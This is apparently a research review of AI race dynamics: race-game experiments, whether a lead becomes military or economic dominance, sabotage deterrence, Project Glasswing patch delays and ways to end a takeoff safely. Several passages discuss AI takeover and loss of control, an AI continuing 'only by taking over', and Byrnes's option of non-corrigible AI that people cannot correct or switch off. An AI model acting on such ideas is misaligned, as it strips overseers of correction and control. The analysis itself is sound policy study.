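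They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence suggests that more people are worried, but it doesn't measure C, because a government can found a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse.

### What the contest costs in months

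None of these models estimates how much calendar time rivalry takes away. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does so for takeoff, the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. It estimates that three racing laboratories would get through takeoff in 18 months. They would take 69 months if a common rule set the share of computing power they used for capability research in their joint interest. Under that rule, the chance of catastrophe during takeoff would fall from 75% to about 4%.

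Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then works out how strongly laboratories would have to be competing for the prize to make them choose that speed. Given those inputs, the model shows how much more slowly the laboratories would want to go if they acted together, but it does not show that takeoff will take 18 months.

Two forces make a laboratory go faster than the common rule would allow. It bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and finishing earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. The second force is much stronger in the main case. At the assumed speed, an extra month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. A laboratory that ignored the danger to others but had no prize to compete for would accept that delay for a reduction of less than one point, so in the model, laboratories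 refuse it mainly because of the contest.

If the contest between laboratories ended but they still ignored the danger to others, more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule would close. But the share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the disregard for others first. Gan's average over both orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

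A laboratory that slows down alone loses much of its lead. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power spent on capability research, from 50% to 25%, delays arrival from 18 months to about 22. That delay is more than twice the six-week gap between Google and Anthropic in October. Rivals would slow down only partly in response, so the industry would get only part of the benefit of a common rule. Safety audits don't remove the pressure either if each laboratory still gains as much from going faster.

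In this model, however, all laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead by spending more on research, and each laboratory's research would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. Gan notes that real publication is slower and less complete, and would also reach foreign rivals. Publishing everything would remove the reason to race by reducing L in the lead budget to zero, so nobody would have a head start to use for protection.

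In Gan's model, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, more laboratories make each one race harder, provided that the total danger at a given speed stays the same. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, individual laboratories may become more cautious, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that an industry has a fixed pool of resources. They similarly find that dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if somebody achieves AGI.

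### What people do in a race game

The models assume players calculate correctly and pursue their own interests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. The average age was 28, and 44% were from South Africa.

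Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more right away. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

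The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and the chance was proportionally lower for one who had chosen it in fewer rounds.

This design gives players a strong incentive to cut corners slightly. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both always choose Unsafe at that level of risk, they expect only about 7 units each.

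Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose it in 56% of decisions at both levels. They also expected willingness to take risks, measured by a separate gambling task, to predict who would choose Unsafe, but it did not. They later added the 10% group, in which participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference was statistically significant but fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation.

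The findings about rivalry come from analyses that were not planned in advance. The clearest is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. For somebody who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 83%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. Some of this may be because certain pairs were more reckless than others. A second analysis, which allowed for these differences, gave an effect roughly half as large that narrowly missed statistical significance.

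The experiment gives weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than for the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.11). When both had just chosen Unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

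Even the copying is an association that may not be causal, because each choice depended on everything both players had done earlier. The models with all these factors explain only about 4% of the variation in choices, though the measure used usually gives low values.

These results are hard to apply to companies and states. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, while a company's decision passes through executives, investors and safety staff, and a government's also involves the military and voters. More importantly, the setback hurt only the player who took the risk. The models of AI races are mostly about a catastrophe that also hurts the careful side, so the experiment couldn't test whether people ignore a shared danger or race to save others from a less careful rival.

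The experiment shows that a race can produce a lot of unsafe behaviour even when nobody is unusually fond of risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models in place of people and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later experiments should let players monitor each other, make binding commitments or agree to slow down together, to test whether these measures can stop one unsafe move from leading to another.

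## Whether a lead can become dominance

Race models usually assume a large prize for whoever gets powerful AI first. In arguments about countries, that prize is often a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. For a technical lead to become such an advantage, AI labour has to speed up research, the research has to produce better weapons or a much larger economy, and the leader has to gain power over its rivals before they catch up.

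### From faster research to military power

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a strong case that a lead can become military dominance. He expects superintelligence to supply the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. They would also solve robotics, so factories could run without human workers and produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

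Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

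This is the same reasoning as Kokotajlo's about the Industrial Revolution, and it depends on how fast technology advances. Military technology would have to advance roughly 40 to 100 times as fast as before for China's measured lag of three to eight months to equal 25 years of ordinary progress.

The coalition also had its weapons in the field. It had spent years building them and training people to use them, and it bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war. An AI developer with a brilliant drone design still has to manufacture the drones. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. If strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, slow progress in robotics could hold the leader back.

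Aschenbrenner expects automated industry to grow by tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade. The size of the gap depends on how long rivals go without the same technology. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the leader's begins growing at 30% a year while the follower's grows at 3%. After ten years, the leader's economy is about ten times as large. If the follower also reaches 30% after six months, the leader's economy stays about 12% larger.

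Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar objection about AI itself. Very advanced AI might easily defeat an army with only today's AI, but the leader's rival will probably have AI much closer to the leader's own. In their example, which numbers the levels of AI capability, level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. For instance, a system that could break into any of today's military networks might fail against networks that a slightly weaker system had already repaired.

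A leader would therefore need a large gap, and rivals can keep it small by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where only level 5 can stop the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They think reaching level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. They accept that AI might eventually help companies defend themselves, and that better methods could let a leader pull far ahead.

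### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in most ways, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that ability to retaliate, would give the leader complete control over a nuclear-armed rival.

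The leader could get one by destroying the rival's weapons before launch, shooting them down afterwards, or both. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make this possible. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage the weapons, and automated factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

The leader would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If the rival launches these and the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 79% chance that at least one gets through. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defences stopped 99% of 300 missiles. Even at that rate, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the 15 gets through. The leader also couldn't rehearse the whole operation against a real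 opponent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. The paper presents this as less certain, and compares people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty is a problem for a leader who needs to know in advance that an attack will work, but it is less reassuring to a rival, which may fear an attack even if it would probably fail.

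Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their doubts about dominance to argue against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither country races. They then cut the score for racing alone to 3, because winning may not bring dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if its rival races, a country still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so in their table racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better. Their argument also depends on their claim that a country can make its rival less likely to race by not racing itself.

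### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing so much faster than others that they no longer matter economically. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how this could happen, though its conclusions are tentative.

Advanced AI could let a country turn output into more workers, by building chips and robots that produce still more output. Growth could then speed up as an economy gets larger, much as AI research might speed up as AI improves. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and one isolated country starts out twice as large as another. By the time the larger country's output has grown tenfold, the smaller country's has not yet doubled, and the larger economy is 11 times the size of the smaller one.

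Trade changes this result because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if everyone had the same AI, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

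No country can currently make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. A sudden end to trade could cut output severely everywhere. But a leader with more than half of world output might still end up ahead of the others, and it could reduce its losses by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a much more serious obstacle. Others can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. AI companies would also want to use existing factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might show a German company how to build robots in its own factories. Those robots could build more robots, so much of the new industry would be in Germany from the start. The American government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers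 to Chinese competitors.

A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets may be much easier to keep once AI does the research, because spies would find few or no people to recruit who knew the important details. The reader thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. Having AI do the research could slow its theft, but customers could still take apart robots they had bought.

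A single company would find dominance harder to achieve. Forethought imagined a company that gains a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its stock every month. Forethought expected each doubling to take about a year soon after human-level AI arrived, and considered the scenario unlikely. It later judged the scenario more likely, because a burst of software progress might give the company much better AI before it started building.

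### When an economic lead feeds itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models what would make such a gap keep widening. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains produce further gains so quickly that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could force others to obey.

The model compares a leader and a follower. Let x be the gap in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it, with zero meaning that they are level. Both gaps are measured in logarithms. When chips are plentiful and the initial head start is over, the gaps change as follows:

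dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = −bz + ρx

Here a is how fast the follower closes the quality gap by copying, and b is how fast it catches up in use. β is how much wider use improves the technology, for example by providing data, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. If a and b are both positive, the gaps keep widening when

βρ > ab

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps widen, even though each gap would shrink without the other. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If a is negative, a lead in technology grows on its own, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gaps widen regardless of how the gap in use changes.

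A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily save the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on more chips, use AI more widely and earn still more. Let d be how fast the follower closes the gap in chips and μ how strongly extra income increases the leader's investment in them. If other investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > a(d − μ)

If a and d are 0.2 and μ is 0.1, β has to be above 0.2. Sytsma associates a μ of 0.1 with a country putting about 10% of its output into AI infrastructure, comparable to wartime mobilisation. If μ is only 0.05, β has to be above 0.6.

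Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The follower eventually caught up in about 20% of them, whatever the length of the head start. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

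A longer head start made the hundredfold gap more common. With fast investment, the gap occurred in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. The head start barely affected whether the follower caught up, but this result is less informative because, in these equations, the head start sets the size of the first gap and has no effect on whether gaps grow or shrink.

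These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew each uncertain quantity evenly from a wide range. The range for the parameter *a* made technological leads self-reinforcing in about 62% of draws, and those draws produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The upper end of that range also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. The simulations therefore give little reason to expect a decisive economic advantage if the follower automates its research a few months later. They show that such an advantage is possible without an intelligence explosion, but it was rare. Reinvestment in chips produced 80 of the hundredfold gaps this way, and the flywheel alone produced two.

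The cause of the gap also affects whether the follower can stop it. Sytsma simulated a follower that waits until the leader is five times as rich and then tries to restrict the leader's chips, infrastructure and progress. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. Acting earlier helped, so a worried rival has a reason to act before it has proof.

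The model assumes that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances and war. It also keeps catch-up rates constant, although a follower would probably try harder as it fell further behind. Sytsma notes that if the model allowed for this, the gap could become very large but stop short of widening endlessly.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it first tested one, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union did. This lead was far longer than any measured gap in AI today, but it did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union, which in those four years helped bring communist governments to power across much of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.

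One reason the United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into dominance was that it had few bombs, about 13 in 1947 and about 170 in 1949. Aircraft would have had to carry them through Soviet defences, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American leaders also didn't want another war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues mention, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but the American government did not follow his advice.

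The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than expected. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. But spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviets details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

Aschenbrenner treats nuclear weapons as a precedent for using a lead to make the world safer. In his account, America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military power. But the main treaty opened for signature only in 1968, after four other countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate it. The treaty is a better example of rivals agreeing to stop others from joining them than of a leader imposing rules on its main rival.

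AI could give a leader a larger advantage than the atomic bomb did, because AI could also design its successor and build factories. Four years as the only holder of superintelligence might bring many new weapons and the means to produce them. But a thief with enough chips to run a model could copy it much more easily than the Soviet Union could build reactors and process plutonium. Russia and China can also already retaliate with nuclear weapons, a danger America did not face in 1947.

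### How the prospect of dominance can end a lead

A country that expects its rival to become dominant has a reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already limits what the United States and China can do. If either openly sought dominance, the other could secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which any attack would bring devastating retaliation.

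The leader's AI could threaten a rival's survival whether the leader keeps control of it or loses it. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to keep the threat of sabotage from leading to war by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and letting other countries see more of what happens inside them.

The possibility of sabotage adds another deadline to the lead budget. If A is the time before a rival attacks the leader's project, then the leader needs

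min(L, A) ≥ S + P

A developer with a two-year lead has only six months for safety and protection if its rival will attack after six months. The developer's own actions can change when that attack comes. Keeping the project secret may delay an attack because rivals don't know about it, or bring one forward because they assume the worst. Protective measures that look like preparations for conquest could also bring an attack forward, leaving less time to finish them.

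Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that deterrence might slow a race, but they doubt it would stay stable. AI systems may become good enough at finding and fixing security flaws to defeat cyberattacks, which would leave missiles as the main threat. A country might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also works only if both sides understand and believe the threat.

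Deterrence would probably also weaken over time, because developers will eventually be able to train powerful systems without large data centres that others can find and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the delay could still help safety research. They also worry that countries trying to outwit each other would train their AI systems to seek power, though they note that countries might do this anyway.

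*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, in reply to critics, that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage rather than let a rival's lead become insurmountable. This argument is a reason to plan for such threats, but it doesn't show that sabotage would be precise enough to stop a project without starting a war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, weighs how likely a preventive attack is. An attack may not happen because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an apparently harmless computing project. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a country might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to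 the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war over the island.

The three risks in the paper's title are war, a rival overtaking the country that started the race, and people losing control of AI altogether. An attempt to gain dominance can therefore fail even if nobody attacks the leader.

A race could also cause a war that neither side intended. Countries can count each other's missiles more easily than they can judge each other's AI, so both sides might think they would win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had disabled some of its defences. A country that feared a disarming strike, even an impossible one, might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, or prepare to launch them after less warning.

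A decisive strategic advantage also requires some person, group or government to keep control of the most powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes this less likely, because people have less time to check each system. The same rapid progress that could let one country dominate others could instead leave its AI in charge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers' agreement is not independent support.

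### When a safe system serves a tyrant

If the leader does keep control, the result could still be a dictatorship. Past dictators have needed soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey, and use AI surveillance and lie detection to find anyone disloyal.

Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States and its democratic allies to win. He thinks their governments would be more likely to preserve freedom and a variety of values. But he also writes that "it will be difficult for anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use the power to crush opposition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. An elected president or the head of an AI company might gain control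 of systems that no court or legislature could restrain.

Better alignment could increase this danger relative to AI takeover. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if we learn AI is unlikely to escape human control, that may be a reason to think misuse more likely, since a would-be dictator needs AI that follows orders. A leading developer could therefore spend months on safety work and end up with a system that passes every test of obedience but has no protection against misuse by the people giving the orders.

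The economic route to dominance raises the same problem. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would have to stop its companies from selling technology abroad, even though the sales would make the country richer. Forethought expects this to be difficult in the United States, because companies compete with each other and many Americans value trade and freedom. A small group that had seized power could do it more easily by having obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy. The leaders most able to keep their country's technology from spreading may therefore be those who have already removed the limits on their own power.

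## Using a lead to protect the world without ruling it

A leader with a safe system could protect other people without gaining power over them. It could repair weaknesses before attackers find them, show governments evidence of danger, help countries check that others are keeping to an agreement, and give its safety methods to rivals. The time this takes is the protection time, P, in the lead budget. A more capable AI system doesn't necessarily shorten this time, because much of it depends on people outside the leading company, who have to install the repairs, pass laws and adopt the methods.

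In 2026, Anthropic tried repairing weaknesses first by giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The trial covered only hacking, and the model was far from superintelligent, but the trial shows how long such repairs take.

### The head start from Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company was holding the model back from the public to give the software industry time to prepare. At first, about 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Google, according to Dora, who writes for the AI company WaveSpeed.

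In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was also scanning customers' code with a newer model, Mythos 5, and giving them the results but not access to the model.

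Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Anthropic could work on those safeguards while its partners repaired their software, which took less time than doing one after the other.

Companies quickly fixed flaws in software they controlled. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Business customers using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

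Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, took much longer. The model first lists a suspected flaw. A security firm may then reproduce it and write a report, but Anthropic has sent most reports to maintainers without that check. A maintainer then writes a fix, which users have to install. The May figures below come from Anthropic's progress report and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's own dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

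| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all Claude models. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, or about three a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the other 4,458 reports.

The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, checked 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). But even if half of the outstanding reports need no fix, fixing the rest would take nearly two years.

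Most of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, is much harsher. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since early September. Anthropic's total is higher, at 629, because it counts a flaw as patched if a fix appeared after the company sent its report (*About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic. Most of those flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in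 time.

Meanwhile, rivals were catching up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, but its lead over its closest rival appears to have been much shorter. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be comparable. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, pointed out that anyone could already use it. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

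OpenAI could still watch for misuse and ban accounts. AISI notes that developers permanently lose those options when they publish a model's weights. The first comparable open-weight model was therefore a more serious deadline. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it was already too late to keep such abilities away from attackers. That was a little early for open models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* quotes the security-testing company XBOW, which thought that GLM-5.2, June's best open model, would have been the next Mythos only if it had come out six months earlier. The deadline arrived by mid-September with the release of the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests.

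Defenders therefore had about three weeks before a comparable model was on general sale, and about 23 weeks before one was free to download. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level in 6 to 12 months. On 8 September, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, out of more than 26,000 suspected ones. Five months was probably enough for Mozilla to deal with the flaws the model had found, but at the measured pace, P for open-source software as a whole was well over a year.

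Faster progress would make the same delays more harmful. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber abilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow by about two-thirds in the 90 days that maintainers conventionally get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it.

The practice of restricting access spread to a competitor. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing, but kept its strongest defensive abilities for trusted users, according to SC Media.

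### What other kinds of protection need

A head start also lets a leader show governments a danger before attackers can exploit it. Officials need a demonstration that independent experts can check and that doesn't spread the dangerous ability. Governments can then issue warnings within weeks. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action about 11 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

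Congress can take several years to pass a law, so a lead of a few months is useful mainly if officials have drafted rules in advance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Mythos Preview proved that AI models now matter to national strategy, but he worries that the first policy responses are at least a year behind the technology. He wants governments to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to have the power to block unsafe ones.

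People may also distrust the evidence, especially when it comes from a company that sells the technology. VulnCheck's reviewer wondered at first whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. Tests by a public body such as AISI help reduce this distrust. But even those tests may persuade a rival government to speed up, because showing that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also shows that it is powerful enough to be useful.

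Agreements to slow down need a way to detect cheating. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* argues that countries could monitor the world's computing power because so few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could record chips at the factory, follow them to data centres and compare each centre's declared work with its power use. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that a leader's AI systems could design better tools, such as an AI inspector that sees a rival's secrets but reports only whether the rival is complying.

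Inspections based on existing records might start within months, but new chips with built-in monitoring would take years to design, manufacture and install. Smuggled chips, hidden data centres or training methods that need far fewer chips could defeat the system. A country might also refuse a monitoring device designed by its rival's AI, for fear of a hidden flaw.

Sharing safety methods with rivals could be much quicker, since a developer can publish a technique in a day. A rival then has to test the technique on its own models, which may work differently, and may have to retrain them. It also has to believe that the leader isn't trying to slow it down. Even a rival that trusts the method may decide that it costs too much to use.

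### Four possible endings

The alignment tax largely determines how a takeoff can end safely. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap describes four ways to stop rivals from building misaligned superintelligence after the leader has handed over to trusted AI systems.

| Ending | If safety is cheap | If safety is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Share the solution | Rivals adopt it willingly | Rivals who are racing hard ignore it |
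| Outrun rivals | Even a small lead lasts a while | A small lead disappears quickly |
| Stop them by regulation | Rules need little enforcement | Rules have to bind everyone |
| Stop them by sabotage | Probably unnecessary | Possible, but very dangerous |

Sharing would leave the world with many developers and many aligned systems. But even a tax that sounds low can be too high for rivals. With a year to go, a 10% tax delays a developer by about six weeks, which is how far Google was behind Anthropic in October. Few companies in a close race would accept that delay voluntarily.

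If rivals refuse the solution, the leader could try to stay ahead of them while using it alone. Suppose the leader starts L months ahead and the solution slows its progress by a fraction s (the tax), while its rival isn't slowed. The lead then shrinks by s months every month, so it lasts L/s months. A three-month lead lasts 30 months with a tax of 10%, but only six with a tax of 50%. The leader would have to build defences, or persuade others to act, before the lead ran out.

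Regulation can work even when safety measures are very burdensome, because a company loses no ground if its competitors have to take them too. This requires a government willing to act and, for foreign rivals, an agreement that countries can verify. Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a version in which the leading company persuades the government to ban all its competitors from building AI. That might stop careless rivals, but one company would then control the most powerful technology in the world.

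Sabotage is the only one of the four options that needs nobody's consent. It could provoke the attacks and wars that make a race for dominance dangerous, and Greenblatt and Larsen put outright world takeover in the same category. A leader that wants to protect the world without ruling it therefore has a strong reason to keep the safety tax low, because the higher the tax, the more it has to rely on stopping its rivals instead of helping them.

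### Whether defence with a head start can beat attack

Even if most developers adopt a shared solution, one developer may still build a dangerous system, and safe systems would then have to stop it. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios they would fail. Attack is often easier than defence. People may not trust good AI systems with the power they need, and those systems may also lack the resources.

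Attackers have an advantage partly because they can try many weaknesses and need only one to work. If defenders have fixed 99% of the weaknesses in a system and an attacker tries 100 of the original ones at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one still works.

Good systems also have to follow rules that an out-of-control system can ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI that does what its owners intend will have to obey the law, because the owners are liable for what it does. So it may have no right to enter someone else's computers to shut down a dangerous system. If it acted illegally, the backlash might be so strong that it could continue only by taking over.

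Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks the remaining options may all be extreme, such as building massive defences or forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI. Another option is relying on friendly AI systems that are not corrigible, meaning people could not correct them or switch them off. Such systems could respond without waiting for permission, but a mistake in their goals might be permanent.

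Holden Karnofsky, who writes the Cold Takes blog, is more hopeful. *Racing Through a Minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield where anyone who sets off a mine could kill everybody. He argues that careful developers should look for a safe path, warn others about the mines and watch for anyone about to step on one. Once they have safe systems, they should also urgently deploy them, a strategy he calls defensive deployment. Those systems could repair security flaws, help with alignment research and detect dangerous projects. They would also take opportunities to earn money and gain influence that a dangerous system might otherwise use to grow.

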